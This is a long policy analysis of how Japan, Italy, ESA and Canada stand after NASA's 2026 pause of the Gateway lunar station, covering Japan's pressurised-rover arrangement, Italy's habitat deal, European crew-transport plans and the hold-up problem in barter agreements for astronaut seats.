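Most of Japan's Gateway equipment was for I-Hab, the European living quarters. Japan was to provide the machines that circulate the air, supply oxygen, control pressure, temperature and humidity, and remove carbon dioxide and harmful gases, according to *ゲートウェイ居住棟プロジェクト*, a leaflet from the Japanese space agency, JAXA. Japan was also to provide batteries for both I-Hab and HALO, the American habitat.

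In July 2020 NASA and MEXT, the Japanese science ministry, signed the *Joint Exploration Declaration of Intent for Lunar Cooperation*, which set out what each hoped to contribute. Japan would test its new freighter, HTV-X, and the two sides would explore whether it could supply Gateway. Two years later, in MEXT and NASA's *Implementing Arrangement Concerning Cooperation on the Civil Lunar Gateway*, Japan committed to fly one mission that would carry four tonnes of pressurised cargo and reach the station in less than 30 days. Japan therefore promised a freighter flight as well as the equipment in return for its single seat.

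Japan had made more progress on the habitat equipment than on the cargo flight when NASA paused the station. In December 2021, JAXA held its review for making the equipment a full project (佐々木 and 辻, 2022, *ゲートウェイ居住棟プロジェクト移行審査の結果について*), so it had probably been paying for development for about four years. The cargo flight was still four years away, and Japan can avoid much of the flight's cost.

### What each side does for the rover

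MEXT and NASA's sixteen-page *Implementing Arrangement Concerning Lunar Surface Exploration Using the Pressurized Rover*, signed in Washington on 9 April 2024, sets out the details. Japan will design, build and test the rover and deliver it to a place in the United States that NASA chooses. NASA will launch, land and unload the rover, position it on the surface, and carry the crews and spare parts.

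After delivering the rover, Japan will control it from Japan, whether or not anyone is on board, and must provide a back-up control centre, maintenance and all the spares. It must also give NASA a driving simulator for training in the United States. NASA plans crewed missions, and Japan plans uncrewed ones except when the rover is near other Artemis equipment.

The two agencies aim to launch the rover in 2031. The arrangement lasts ten years after the rover reaches the surface, or until the end of 2050 if that comes first. A rover that arrived on time would serve until about 2041.

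The arrangement gives no price for the rover or the landings, and the main text of MEXT's *月面探査等における当面の取組と進め方について 2026（案）* (2026), a draft policy on lunar exploration from August, gives none either. This makes it hard to judge whether two landings are good value, especially as Japan has also taken on ten years of upkeep.

### What triggers each landing

NASA will use reasonable efforts to provide Japan with "two (2) astronaut flight opportunities on the lunar surface", but it decides when they happen, and no event automatically entitles Japan to a landing. In setting the timing, NASA will consider the programme's progress and constraints, Japan's request for the earliest possible assignments, and major milestones for the rover, such as its first deployment on the Moon.

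The seats do not formally depend on delivery of the rover. NASA could land a Japanese astronaut before the rover leaves Earth, much as it flew Jeremy Hansen before Canada had built its arm. But the wording also allows NASA to cite the deployment milestone and hold back one or both landings until the rover is on the Moon.

The timing of the landings greatly affects Japan's exposure. If a Japanese astronaut landed in 2028, Japan would have received half of what it was promised three years before the rover's planned launch. If NASA waited until the rover was in place, Japan would have paid for the whole vehicle before any of its astronauts landed.

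Japan's one political argument for an early flight is a goal the American and Japanese leaders announced in April 2024, that a Japanese astronaut would be the first non-American to land on the Moon. The goal is in their joint statement but not in the arrangement, so NASA could miss it without breaching anything the agencies signed. ESA is now asking for a place on Artemis IV, the first planned landing, so a European could land before any Japanese astronaut.

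### Conditions that favour NASA

NASA's main advantage is its control over timing. It also sets crew qualifications and manages crew time, power and communications. A joint forum will plan how to use the rover, but Japan has no guaranteed share of the rover's working time.

Japan got more say in managing the rover than in managing Gateway, where the NASA chair of each board decides. NASA and Japan co-chair every rover board, and if they cannot agree, either can escalate the matter, ultimately to the NASA administrator and the Japanese minister. But NASA keeps final authority over how the rover fits into Artemis missions.

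JAXA will own the rover, but it would be worth little on the Moon if NASA stopped sending crews. Japan would also need the joint management board's approval to let any third party use it, including another country's astronauts.

Either side can leave the rover arrangement with a year's notice, but it must "endeavor to minimize any negative impact" on the other. Unlike Canada's Gateway agreement, the arrangement has no clauses on recognising past work or finding another project for stranded hardware.

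Its legal foundation is also weaker. The arrangement falls under the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Framework Agreement for Cooperation in the Exploration and Use of Outer Space* (2023), a binding treaty that covers joint space projects outside the space station partnership. Under that treaty, arrangements between the two governments' agencies do not create rights or obligations in international law. Japan's two landings therefore rest on a non-binding document, as its Gateway seat did.

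The framework makes all joint work subject to available funds. An agency with budget problems must notify and consult its partner as soon as possible, but unlike the Gateway agreement, the framework does not require reasonable efforts to obtain funding. Japan therefore could not use Canada's argument about the May 2025 budget request if a president asked Congress to drop the rover mission.

The agencies would try to resolve any dispute, and then the governments would consult. There is no provision for arbitration, even by agreement. Either government can end the framework on six months' notice, but its terms would continue to cover existing arrangements, so ending it would not by itself end the rover deal.

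### Why the rover deal did not need Gateway

The 2024 arrangement mentions Gateway in its preamble, as something that will help make lunar exploration sustainable, and in its description of Artemis. It also calls for the agencies to coordinate with Gateway's boards if they use the station during rover missions. None of these passages makes the rover or the landings depend on the station.

Under the arrangement, NASA must transport crews to and from the lunar surface but can choose the route and vehicle. NASA's pause of Gateway made some of the wording outdated, but every duty concerning the rover could still be met.

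Keeping the deals separate also protected Japan's rover deal against a US withdrawal from the space station treaty. Withdrawal would automatically end the arrangement for Japan's Gateway seat, but the rover deal would continue because the framework agreement excludes activities under that treaty.

### What Japan said after the pause

The first official Japanese document to appear after the announcement seems to have been prepared before it. On 27 March 2026, three days after the pause, a government advisory subcommittee received MEXT's *国際宇宙探査及びISSを含む地球低軌道を巡る最近の動向* (2026), slides on recent developments in space exploration. The slides listed $1.15 billion for Gateway in the 2026 US budget, well above its usual $700 million to $800 million, and included carrying Gateway modules among the planned uses of the SLS rocket. One slide still had a drafter's reminder to update it before the meeting.

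By July, a later set of MEXT slides under the same title, *国際宇宙探査及びISSを含む地球低軌道を巡る最近の動向* (2026), reported the pause and placed the rover in the second phase of NASA's base, from 2029 to 2032. NASA had placed the rover in that phase from the start. In March, FOX Weather's *NASA pauses Gateway lunar-orbit space station to build lunar base* reported that Isaacman expected significant contributions from foreign partners in that phase, and gave Japan's rover as an example.

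The US government publicly reaffirmed the rover deal in March 2026, the same month NASA stopped Gateway. According to MEXT, a US fact sheet issued after a summit between the American and Japanese leaders listed the rover, the Japanese landings and wider cooperation on the Moon base.

The August draft keeps the rover's 2031 launch target despite the pause and reports that the rover entered basic design in November 2025. The rover's role may have grown, since MEXT now describes it as an important element of a permanent base.

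In the same draft, MEXT notes that the 2022 arrangement promised one Gateway flight, and that NASA has paused the station and will review its future with the partners. It neither names a replacement flight nor asks for one. For the review, MEXT asks that Japan be able to use its life-support technology and knowledge on the lunar surface and in low Earth orbit. Japan may be pursuing another flight in private, but its published priority is to keep the technology in use.

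That order may be sensible, because Japan already has two landings to protect and pressing hard for a third could complicate the talks about when the first two take place. The rover arrangement also lets the agencies add new Japanese contributions and further surface flights, so they could record an exchange there if NASA agreed to one.

### Where the life-support equipment could go

The most obvious use is in Japan's own rover, where JAXA would be its own customer. Astronauts will live in the rover, so it needs clean air, steady pressure and a way to remove carbon dioxide. MEXT's draft does not commit JAXA to this, and the agency would have to adapt equipment designed for weightlessness and a much larger cabin, but many of the engineers' skills would still apply.

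The base will also need habitats. MEXT's July slides list housing, transport and logistics as areas where partners could contribute more during the third phase, from 2032. Japan could offer life support for a habitat that another country builds, as it did for I-Hab. ESA is also still designing I-Hab for now, which gives JAXA a reason to finish the design of its part.

JAXA has already tested some of the underlying technology on the International Space Station, where Japanese astronaut Kimiya Yui tried out a device for removing carbon dioxide during his stay from August 2025 to January 2026. The test was preparation for future exploration missions. The stations that will replace the International Space Station after 2030 will also need such devices, though nobody has yet announced an order for Japan's.

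The HTV-X freighter has the clearest alternative use. The first one reached the space station in October 2025, and Japan plans five more supply flights there, according to MEXT's (2026) summary of the government's space timetable. One later mission has lost its destination.

None of this gets Japan its seat back. If JAXA puts its air equipment in the rover, Japan would save some development money on a vehicle it had already promised, but NASA would receive nothing extra and would have no reason to offer another flight in return.

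### Foresight or luck?

Japan's position in 2026 appears to be the result of planning, since it sought a place both at Gateway and on the surface well before anyone proposed cancelling the station. In the July 2020 declaration, MEXT and NASA said they intended to arrange for Japanese astronauts to fly to both. JAXA was already studying a pressurised rover with private companies, and the two agencies expected to cover Gateway and surface work in separate agreements.

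But the declaration describes Gateway as a command post and docking port for operations on the surface, so the two contributions were meant to work together. It does not present the rover as insurance. A simpler explanation for the separate agreements is that Gateway's negotiators could treat a station around the Moon as an extension of the International Space Station, but would have found it much harder to describe a surface vehicle that way.

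Japan's policy in July 2024, three months after the rover deal, was similar. MEXT's *月面探査等における当面の取組と進め方について2026【ポイント】（案）* (2026), a short guide to the new draft, reprints a summary of the earlier policy. The summary lists the rover, a lunar positioning system and Gateway as Japan's contributions to Artemis. The stated reasons for the rover are that it combines transport with living space and would greatly extend the area astronauts can explore. The summary does not mention the possibility of NASA dropping the rover or Gateway.

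The 2024 policy favoured technologies in which Japan had an advantage or which would have wide uses later. This showed foresight, because such technologies are easier to reuse when a project ends. It helps explain why Japan has several possible uses for its life-support work, but not why NASA kept the rover and stopped the station.

That part was luck, because in 2020 Gateway looked like the safer investment. It had a treaty behind it, companies were preparing to build its first modules, and NASA planned to launch them in 2023, while the rover was only a concept. If NASA had kept the station and postponed long surface stays to save money, Japan would have had somewhere to install its life support but no early use for its rover.

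Japan's two deals are easier to compare with each other than with other countries' deals. The same ministry negotiated both with NASA, and both promised seats in non-binding documents. The rover arrangement had weaker terms on funding and exit, yet the pause did not affect it, so better drafting cannot explain why it survived. Unlike the Gateway equipment, the rover suited NASA's new plan.

The comparison is imperfect because the rover also had more political support, which may have given NASA another reason to keep it. Leaders of both countries had endorsed it in 2024, and the second Trump administration continued to support cooperation on crewed lunar exploration. But the rover's usefulness probably helped create that support, since a rover is easy to endorse when the president wants a base on the Moon.

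### How the next redesign could affect the rover

Making two contributions protected Japan against a change of plan within Artemis, but it would not help if the United States gave up crewed landings, because Japan cannot put people on the Moon on its own. Even if the landings continue, NASA could delay the rover or decide the base does not need it.

Delay is the more likely problem. According to MEXT's July slides, NASA expects to deliver the heavy infrastructure for continuous stays in the third phase of the base, once cargo versions of its crewed landers are in regular use. Japan's rover belongs to the second phase, but a vehicle large enough to live in will probably need a large lander too. If the landers are late, Japan will have to keep its engineers and control teams together while it waits. NASA is only required to make reasonable efforts to deliver the rover, and the arrangement does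 not compensate Japan for the delay.

In May 2026 NASA also chose two open rovers, from the American companies Astrolab and Lunar Outpost, which astronauts will drive in spacesuits. It plans to deploy them by 2028. They cannot replace a vehicle with a cabin, and MEXT calls the role of Japan's rover unique. But if a later administration cut the base back to short visits, crews could explore with the open rovers and do without Japan's.

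Japan could salvage some of the technology. MEXT expects the work to benefit self-driving vehicles and rechargeable fuel-cell systems on Earth. Finding another programme to take a finished rover would be much harder, because that programme would need a large lander and crews on the Moon.

Japan has responded by trying to reduce its dependence on NASA and make itself harder to replace. The August draft calls for independent and regular access to the lunar surface, and for infrastructure technology that would make Japan indispensable to other countries. The government is paying the Japanese company ispace to develop technology for precise landings near the Moon's poles. This could give Japan its own way to deliver equipment, but its astronauts would still need an American lander.

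Japan will have more to lose each year until its first astronaut lands on the Moon, because it will keep spending on the rover without having received a flight in return. NASA plans two landings in 2028, before the rover is due to launch. A seat on either would reduce Japan's potential loss, and Japan has already asked for the earliest possible assignment.

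## How Europe responded: a new Italian deal and plans for independent capability

Europe has three ways to respond to the loss of Gateway. It can offer NASA new hardware to regain a place in its programme, as Italy has done with a habitat for the Moon base. It can develop its own means of launching astronauts, as ESA's director general wants. Or it can work with the other countries that lost out in March 2026, though this has so far only been proposed.

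| Response | What Europe would build | Cost | Earliest result | What Europe would still need from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's deal with NASA | Habitat for the Moon base | Over $5 billion, according to NASA's administrator | Launch in 2033 | Delivery of the habitat, and all crew flights |
| European crew transport | A vehicle and launch system for astronauts | About €10 billion, not approved | About ten years after approval | Crew flights to the Moon |
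| Consortium of middle powers | A lunar outpost with Japan, India, Canada, South Korea and Australia | $20–30 billion | Robotic outpost from 2032, crew from 2038 | Nothing, if the plan worked |

### Italy buys back in

On 31 March 2026, a week after the pause, Italy and NASA signed a statement of intent on a Multi-Purpose Habitat for the lunar surface, according to *Italy and NASA are teaming up to build a base* (2026). Italy could move this quickly because it had started on the habitat before NASA dropped Gateway and turned to the surface, just as Japan already had its rover under way. Benacchio reports in *The first home for the astronauts going to the Moon* that the Italian Space Agency (ASI) had already hired Thales Alenia Space for a two-year final design study after NASA approved the concept.

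Italy also had an industrial reason to hurry. Thales Alenia Space was working on I-Hab in Turin and had built the main structure of HALO, so the pause threatened its business on both modules. Italy's space minister, Adolfo Urso, has promised that Italy will build the new habitat in Turin too, according to Sky TG24's *Italia e Usa insieme su sviluppo prima casa dell'uomo sulla Luna* (2026).

The habitat will weigh 15 tonnes and house two astronauts for 7 to 30 days. Thales Alenia Space expects to have it ready in 2032 for launch in 2033, according to Lenta.ru (2026), a Russian news site summarising European Spaceflight's report on the deal.

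Italy now expects more in return. Startmag's *Artemis, this is how the Italy-USA axis towards the Moon is strengthened* reported that the understanding in the spring was for one Italian to fly on a coming Artemis mission. By September NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, was promising "two Italian astronauts on the surface of the Moon". On 8 December he and ASI's head, Mario Cospito, signed an implementing agreement at the Italian embassy in Washington. It sets out who does what in designing, launching, operating and using the habitat, according to Libero Quotidiano's *Storico accordo Italia-Usa per lo sviluppo della prima casa per l’uomo* (2026).

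### How firm are the $5 billion and the two seats?

The $5 billion figure comes from Isaacman. Parsonson reported that he told an Air & Space Forces Association conference on 15 September that Italy was "committing over $5 billion", and called the arrangement a "good deal" with a partner. Isaacman was defending NASA's bargaining, so he had a reason to use the largest number he could. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, called the habitat a strategic investment when the two agencies signed in December, but gave no figure.

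Five billion dollars would be a very large sum for Italy. At ESA's ministerial conference in November 2025, Italy pledged €3.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, according to italynews.online's *An Italian astronaut will be on the next lunar mission*. Spread evenly over the seven years to 2033, the $5 billion for the habitat would come to about $700 million a year, roughly half Italy's annual pledge to ESA. Isaacman's figure may include years of operations after launch, or money that Italy's parliament has yet to approve.

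The status of the seats is also unclear. Vitetta (2026), in *La prima casa sulla Luna sarà Made in Italy*, reports that two Italians will land on the Moon under the December deal. But Meloni did not mention astronauts in her statement, and Libero Quotidiano does not list them among the things the agreement covers. The seats could be promised in the agreement, in a side document, or only in officials' remarks. Even a written promise might not bind NASA, since Japan's two landings are promised in an arrangement that creates no rights under international law.

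Nobody has announced when the Italians would fly. If NASA waits to fly them until the habitat is on the Moon, Italy will have spent most of its money before the first landing. Italy would be wise to ask for an early flight, as Canada did.

Italy is also paying a high price if Isaacman's figure is right. At $5 billion for two seats, each seat costs $2.5 billion, about five times the rough estimate of C$663 million for each of Canada's flights. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Italy, because a landing is worth more than a trip around the Moon and Italian companies will receive most of the money. But Italy would have to value the jobs and technology at several billion dollars for the deal to look cheap.

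### What a separate deal does to ESA's position

ESA negotiates with NASA for all its members, and its main strength is their pooled money. Italy provides €3.5 billion, about 16 percent of the €22 billion budget that 9colonne's *Europe's Artemis crew includes an Italian astronaut* gives for ESA's next three years.

Italy now seems to have secured places on a lunar landing, while ESA is still negotiating for one. Parsonson (2025) pointed out in *Will the first European on the Moon be Italian?* that, as of May 2025, Europe's contributions to Orion and Gateway had not guaranteed any European a place on a landing. ESA had planned to share its three seats among Germany, France and Italy. But Luca Parmitano is already on the Artemis III crew and two more Italians have been promised a landing, so Italy could have three flights before Germany or France has one.

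The deal hurts ESA's negotiating position in several ways:

- NASA can use it as a price. If Italy really is paying $2.5 billion a seat, NASA can ask why ESA should get a landing for service modules that cost about €217 million each.
- The first landings have few places, and a seat for an Italian under the national deal is a seat that NASA can't give to ESA.
- The new habitat takes the role ESA might have wanted for I-Hab. NASA has little reason to accept a converted space station module when Italy is designing one for the surface.
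- Other large members may decide that they would do better on their own. Germany expected the first European flight and lost it, so its government has an obvious reason to consider this.

A reasonable reply is that Italy has done this before. In 1997 it agreed to supply NASA with cargo modules for the International Space Station in return for Italian flights and research time, separately from its contribution through ESA. Italy kept paying into ESA, and the common programme survived. We the Italians' *Two Italian astronauts expected to reach the Moon in expanded NASA partnership* reports that the Italians who land on the Moon will probably come from ESA's astronaut corps and reserves. If so, ESA would gain their experience.

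The 1997 precedent is only partly reassuring, because the early Moon landings don't have room for dozens of European visits, as the station did. Lenta.ru reports that Isaacman has also said NASA should be more selective about its partners as competition with China and Russia on the Moon grows. NASA would then benefit from dealing with national governments, since it could take the offers it wanted and leave ESA with the rest.

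The deal should give Italy itself some influence for a few years. Croci (2026), in *Spazio*, reports that ASI describes the habitat as the key element of the future American lunar architecture. If NASA comes to depend on it, Italy can press for early seats while the habitat is still being built in Turin. But the habitat is a single item, whereas NASA needs a new Orion service module for every mission.

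### Plans for a European crew vehicle

The second response is to depend less on NASA. ESA's member states met in Paris on 9 September 2026 and endorsed a political statement on space exploration. ESA's *A call to boost European space exploration* (2026) lists the statement's three priorities: keeping a European presence in low Earth orbit after the International Space Station closes, strengthening Europe's role on and around the Moon, and using both as steps towards Mars. On the Moon, the members want to combine international cooperation with "targeted autonomy", which presumably means choosing a few things that Europe must be able to do alone.

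In Paris, the members asked ESA for options but did not commit any money. The most expensive option is a European system for launching astronauts. ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, described it in an interview as a ten-year effort costing €10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *ESA Member States to Consider Europe’s Astronaut Options in Rome* (2026). No government has approved that sum. Spread evenly, it would cost about €1 billion a year, roughly a seventh of ESA's current budget.

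Europe depends on American spacecraft to fly its astronauts. Sophie Adenot, the French astronaut who spent nearly eight months on the space station in 2026, travelled both ways in SpaceX Dragon. GeekRadar's *What ESA’s proposed €100 million would buy for European crewed spaceflight* (2026) notes that Europe already builds spacecraft hardware but would take on new responsibilities if it carried people. It would need a capsule that can survive re-entry, an escape system to pull the crew away from a failing rocket, a launch pad that astronauts can use, and teams to recover them from the sea. Europe has some of the other technology it would need. Airbus builds Orion's propulsion and air supply, and ESA's old cargo ships docked with the station automatically.

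*The €260 Million Decision Facing Europe in Rome* (Kriening, 2026) argues that crew flights might also mean a second launch pad at Kourou, French Guiana, for Ariane 6, Europe's main rocket. The pad could win the plan support from governments that care more about rockets than astronauts, but it would make it harder to keep the cost to €10 billion.

The plan's more basic limit is that a vehicle of this kind would carry Europeans only to low Earth orbit, so it would replace ESA's flights on Dragon but not the flights ESA was promised on Artemis. Europe would still need an American lander to reach the Moon's surface, and probably an American capsule.

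Having its own crew vehicle could still help ESA bargain. ESA could turn down a poor offer for flights to low Earth orbit, and could sell or trade seats to Canada and Japan. But a fallback helps a negotiator only if the other side believes it will be available soon, and this vehicle would not be ready until the second half of the 2030s at the earliest. Until then, it would compete for money with the lunar cargo lander and other hardware that ESA is offering NASA in exchange for seats.

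### What ministers will decide in Rome

Ministers from ESA's member states will meet in Rome on 15 December 2026, but they will not decide on the €10 billion. ESA expects the meeting to allow early preparatory work "within existing financial envelopes", so any new project has to start with money that governments have already pledged.

ESA has therefore asked to redirect €260 million from three exploration programmes in which American decisions have freed up funds. According to Parsonson, it would use the money as follows:

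| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Studies of European crew transport | €100 million |
| A robotic mission to the Moon | €100 million |
| Faster delivery of Orion service modules | €60 million |

The whole request is small, at a little over 1 percent of ESA's three-year budget, and the crew transport studies would use 1 percent of the cost Aschbacher has in mind. ESA would learn what a vehicle might cost and which companies could build it, and governments could still drop the idea at the full ministerial conference in 2028. This is a sensible way to start after Gateway, on which Europe spent heavily before knowing whether the station would fly.

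The robotic mission could bring results sooner. Its €100 million is less than half the price of one Orion service module, so it will probably pay only for early work. But Europe is already developing a cargo lander and could launch it on its own rocket, Ariane 6. A European mission that needs no astronauts can go ahead even if NASA changes its plans again. It would also show NASA that Europe can deliver cargo to the base, which is one of the services Aschbacher hopes to trade for a seat.

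Ministers may approve all three items because each is cheap, then underfund all of them in 2028. Euronews' *Europe weighs €10bn plan to launch its own astronauts* (2026) describes the aim as cutting Europe's technological dependence on other states, but studies alone will not achieve that.

### A lunar outpost without the United States

The third response would also include Gateway's other partners. In the spring of 2026, *After Gateway*, published in The Space Review, proposed that ESA, Japan, Canada, India, South Korea and Australia build a permanent outpost at the Moon's south pole. They would sign a binding treaty and set up an organisation with its own legal personality, governed by a council on which each member has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. No single country could then cancel the project the way the United States had just cancelled Gateway.

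The article values the partners' stranded Gateway hardware at up to $3–4 billion. The most original part of its proposal is to count that hardware as founding capital, so that each partner's past spending would reduce what it owes the new project. A finance minister could then present the outpost as a way to recover money instead of a request for more.

This is clever politics, but the accounting is weaker than it seems. The article puts the total cost up to the first crewed operations at $20–30 billion, so the old hardware would cover at most 10 to 20 percent of it. Crediting that hardware would reduce the total bill only if it is useful on the Moon. Otherwise the credit would only change how the members divide the bill, and India, South Korea and Australia would be paying to compensate Europe, Canada and Japan for a decision made in Washington. It is hard to see why they would agree.

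According to the article, I-Hab could serve as the core of a surface habitat "with minimal redesign". That is doubtful for an unfinished module designed for weightlessness, and someone would also have to land it on the Moon. ESA's planned cargo lander can carry about 1.5 tonnes, while Italy's two-person habitat weighs 15 tonnes.

Crew transport is the biggest gap. The article claims that the six agencies cover every capability the outpost needs, but the contributions it lists include no crewed spacecraft or crewed lander. India's Gaganyaan capsule is for low Earth orbit. Aschbacher's €10 billion for a European crew system would use up around half of the consortium's budget, and the members would still have to develop a way to reach the Moon, land on it and return.

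The cost estimate therefore looks much too low. The article cites India's Chandrayaan-3, which landed near the south pole for about $75 million, as evidence that the group's members can work cheaply. But Chandrayaan-3 was a small robotic lander, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of keeping astronauts alive. NASA expects to spend about $20 billion over seven years on its base, and it has already paid for a rocket and a capsule to take people there.

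Political support has also been weak. The article expressed hope that ESA's Council would order a feasibility study in June, but the decisions ESA (2026) listed after the meeting include no such study. The members extended ESA's agreement with India to 2032 and broadened it to cover human and robotic exploration. They also let ESA negotiate over one-month orbital missions that could carry astronauts from partner countries. Both steps fit the article's claim that these agencies are moving closer together, but neither commits anyone to an outpost.

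Since then, the proposed members have mostly gone back to NASA. Canada is redesigning its robotic arm for the lunar surface, Japan is protecting its two promised landings, and Italy has signed for the habitat. Each has something to lose by joining a project whose supporters want it equally distant from the American and Chinese programmes. The article is right that the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for activity on the Moon, would not forbid joining. But a government waiting for NASA to assign its astronaut a seat has a strong practical reason not to.

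ESA would also have trouble with the voting rule. It would probably pay the largest share but have only one of the six votes, and its 23 member states would have to agree on how to cast it.

A smaller version of the consortium is more plausible. The article's second phase, a robotic outpost from 2032, needs only landers, rovers and communications satellites, which several of these countries are already building. Partners could share it without waiting for a crew vehicle. Sharing it would also improve their bargaining position a little, since NASA will want cargo deliveries and communications for its base, and agencies that already work together would find it easier to agree on what to ask for. But they could not credibly threaten to leave Artemis altogether, because NASA knows that none of them can land a person on the Moon.

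### Why Europe is still paying for Orion

ESA wants to spend €60 million, nearly a quarter of the money that American decisions freed, on delivering Orion service modules to NASA sooner. This looks odd in a plan to depend less on the United States.

The main reason is that a European crew vehicle or a consortium could not fly anyone before the later 2030s, and governments want to see their astronauts on the Moon before that. Until then ESA depends on NASA for those flights, and the service module remains its strongest offer. If ESA is late delivering the module NASA needs for its second landing, it would delay a mission on which Europe hopes to have a seat.

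Building Orion's modules also helps Europe become more autonomous. A European capsule would need engines, power and air, and the engineers who know how to supply them are building Orion's modules in Bremen. If the orders stopped, Airbus could lose those engineers before governments decided on a vehicle in 2028. When the member states endorsed their September statement, Aschbacher spoke of both greater autonomy and "remaining a reliable partner", and in this case the two aims are compatible.

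ESA could lose its best leverage sooner by delivering modules faster, because NASA has less reason to offer a seat for a module once it is in Florida. Orion may also have few missions after Artemis V. The ministers could address the first problem by making the €60 million conditional on a named European flight. Faster delivery appears to go beyond what ESA already owes, so ESA could ask for something in return without breaking any promise.

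## What decided which partners lost and which kept a seat

The partners with the best chance of a flight are mostly those building something NASA still wants. Japan's rover suits the Moon base, and NASA still plans Japan's two landings. Europe supplies Orion's service modules and has an astronaut on the Artemis III crew. No partner has announced a replacement for a seat it was due to receive only for station hardware.

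| Contribution | Does NASA still need it? | Had the partner been paid before the pause? | Has it another use? | Was the seat tied to Gateway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion service modules (Europe) | Yes, one for every flight | Largely, for the four that cover station costs; no, for the two that earn seats | Little, beyond a proposed cargo tug | Yes |
| Gateway modules (Europe) | No | No | Likely for Lunar Link, doubtful for I-Hab | Yes |
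| Canadarm3 (Canada) | Not for Gateway; its role at the base is unclear | Half, in effect: Hansen flew just after the pause | Yes, after a redesign | One of two |
| Gateway equipment (Japan) | No | No | Partly, in the rover or another habitat | Yes |
| Pressurised rover (Japan) | Yes, for the Moon base | No | Almost none | No |

NASA's continuing need explains most of these results, but so does whether the seat depended on Gateway, as the last column shows. Every seat to the station lost its destination, while the landing seats traded for the rover and Hansen's trip around the Moon, which did not depend on Gateway, survived.

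Europe's case suggests that NASA's need for a partner's hardware mattered more than the destination in the original promise. Europe's three flights were all to Gateway, yet ESA, which supplies Orion's service module, obtained a crew place eleven weeks after the pause and is negotiating for a landing. Japan got nothing comparable for its Gateway equipment. But European Spaceflight describes the 2020 deal as covering Orion and Gateway work together, so outsiders can't tell which half of the package NASA was responding to.

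Hansen's flight doesn't fit the same explanation well, because NASA had just dropped the station that Canada's robotic arm was meant for. He probably kept his seat because launch was only eight days away.

No partner secured a flight by having another use for its hardware. Canada can adapt its arm for the lunar surface or a commercial station, but it has no new seat. Japan could hardly find another customer for its rover, yet its astronauts' lunar landings are still planned.

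### Why spending first weakens a partner

Once a partner has built something that only NASA can use, NASA can offer less for it and the partner has little choice but to accept. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained it in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978) with the example of a printing press.

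A publisher agrees to pay a printer $5,500 a day. The press costs the printer $4,000 a day to own and $1,500 to run, so the printer just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the printer has installed the press, the publisher can cut its payment by almost $2,000 a day, to just over $3,500, and the printer will still do better by staying than by switching. The printer would not have bought the press on those terms.

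Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), used the term "asset specificity" for how much value an investment loses outside the relationship it was made for. He also pointed out that the buyer can become trapped, because it may have many bidders before it signs a contract but only one practical supplier afterwards. NASA is in that position with the European service module. NASA and its European partners can each hurt the other, which limits how hard either can bargain.

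NASA no longer wants I-Hab at any price, so ESA lost its customer. This is not quite hold-up, because the publisher in the example still wants the press and exploits the printer to get it more cheaply.

The rover fits the theory better. NASA wants it, Japan can't sell it elsewhere, and NASA controls the landing dates. In the 2030s NASA could ask for extra spare parts or more years of upkeep before it named a Japanese crew member, and Japan would find it hard to refuse because it would already have built the rover. Nothing suggests that NASA plans to do this.

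In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described a similar problem between companies and governments, which he called the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a foreign company to open a mine offers it low taxes, because it needs the company's money and skills. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, so the government demands a larger share.

ESA's talks with NASA are somewhat like this. In 2020, ESA agreed to supply hardware in exchange for three flights, and it spent heavily on that basis. After the pause, its director general was asking what more Europe would have to contribute to get a flight to the lunar surface.

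But the theory fits some investments better than others. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) found that manufacturers did not generally lose bargaining power steadily, as mining companies did. A manufacturer that keeps bringing in new technology gives the host a reason to keep treating it well. The service module resembles that kind of investment because NASA needs another one for each mission, while a rover or a habitat is more like an investment in a mine.

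Barter makes the problem worse, because a government waiting for a seat has the most to lose on the day it hands over the hardware, unless its astronaut has already flown. A company has less to lose at that point because it is normally paid on delivery. Turner (2026), in *“Paused” Is Not a Contractual Term*, sorted Gateway's suppliers by how far their work had progressed and judged that those whose hardware the customer had already accepted faced limited financial exposure.

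### Putting a figure on the risk

A partner's exposure is what it would lose if the project ended today:

**exposure = contributions made − benefits received − salvage value**

Salvage value is what the hardware is worth in its best other use, minus the cost of adapting it. The two examples below use estimates because neither Canada nor Europe has published the necessary figures.

Canada may have been better off when Hansen landed than an even spread of spending suggests. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in May that less than C$900 million of MDA's main contract remained. If the remainder was just under that, MDA had used about C$100 million in eleven months. At the same pace, it would have used C$200 million by April 2026. Adding C$327 million for the three smaller contracts brings total contributions to about C$527 million.

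Hansen's flight was worth about C$663 million if it accounted for half of the package. Canada had then received C$136 million more than it had spent, even before counting any salvage value. If payments on the main contract were instead spread evenly over time, Canada lost C$14 million. MDA's spending probably rose as the design advanced, so the true figure may lie between these two. Canada was close to breaking even in either case.

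By contrast, Europe had received no flights for its Gateway modules, so its exposure was whatever it had spent on work it could not reuse. Payload put the modules' cost at hundreds of millions of euros. If Europe had spent €600 million by the pause and could reuse a quarter of the work, mainly on Lunar Link, its exposure was €450 million. The figure falls to €150 million if it had spent €300 million and could reuse half, and rises to €810 million if it had spent €900 million and could reuse a tenth.

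*The End of Gateway*, an analysis by the space consultancy Novaspace, also calls ESA the most exposed international partner, because ESA designed its modules specifically for Gateway, which limits their salvage value. The larger difference between ESA and Canada is that Canada's astronaut flew early.

The two service modules that were to earn ESA seats were safer than I-Hab because NASA was less likely to stop needing them, not because ESA had less money at stake. ESA had ordered them for about €433 million, and like I-Hab, they had brought Europe no flight by the pause. If NASA had dropped Orion, ESA would have lost most of what it had paid for them.

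### What the $3–4 billion estimate counts

The largest public estimate of the partners' stranded hardware is $3–4 billion. It comes from the Space Review article that proposed a lunar outpost without the United States, in which members would get credit for their old hardware, so a high figure helped its case.

The article does not break down the estimate or specify whether it covers money already spent or the full cost of finishing the hardware. The sentence with the estimate lists Lunar View, Lunar Link, and Japan's life support and batteries. I-Hab and Canadarm3 appear just before it and are presumably included. The article first describes the investment as "up to" $3–4 billion, then omits "up to" when it proposes crediting the money to the new project.

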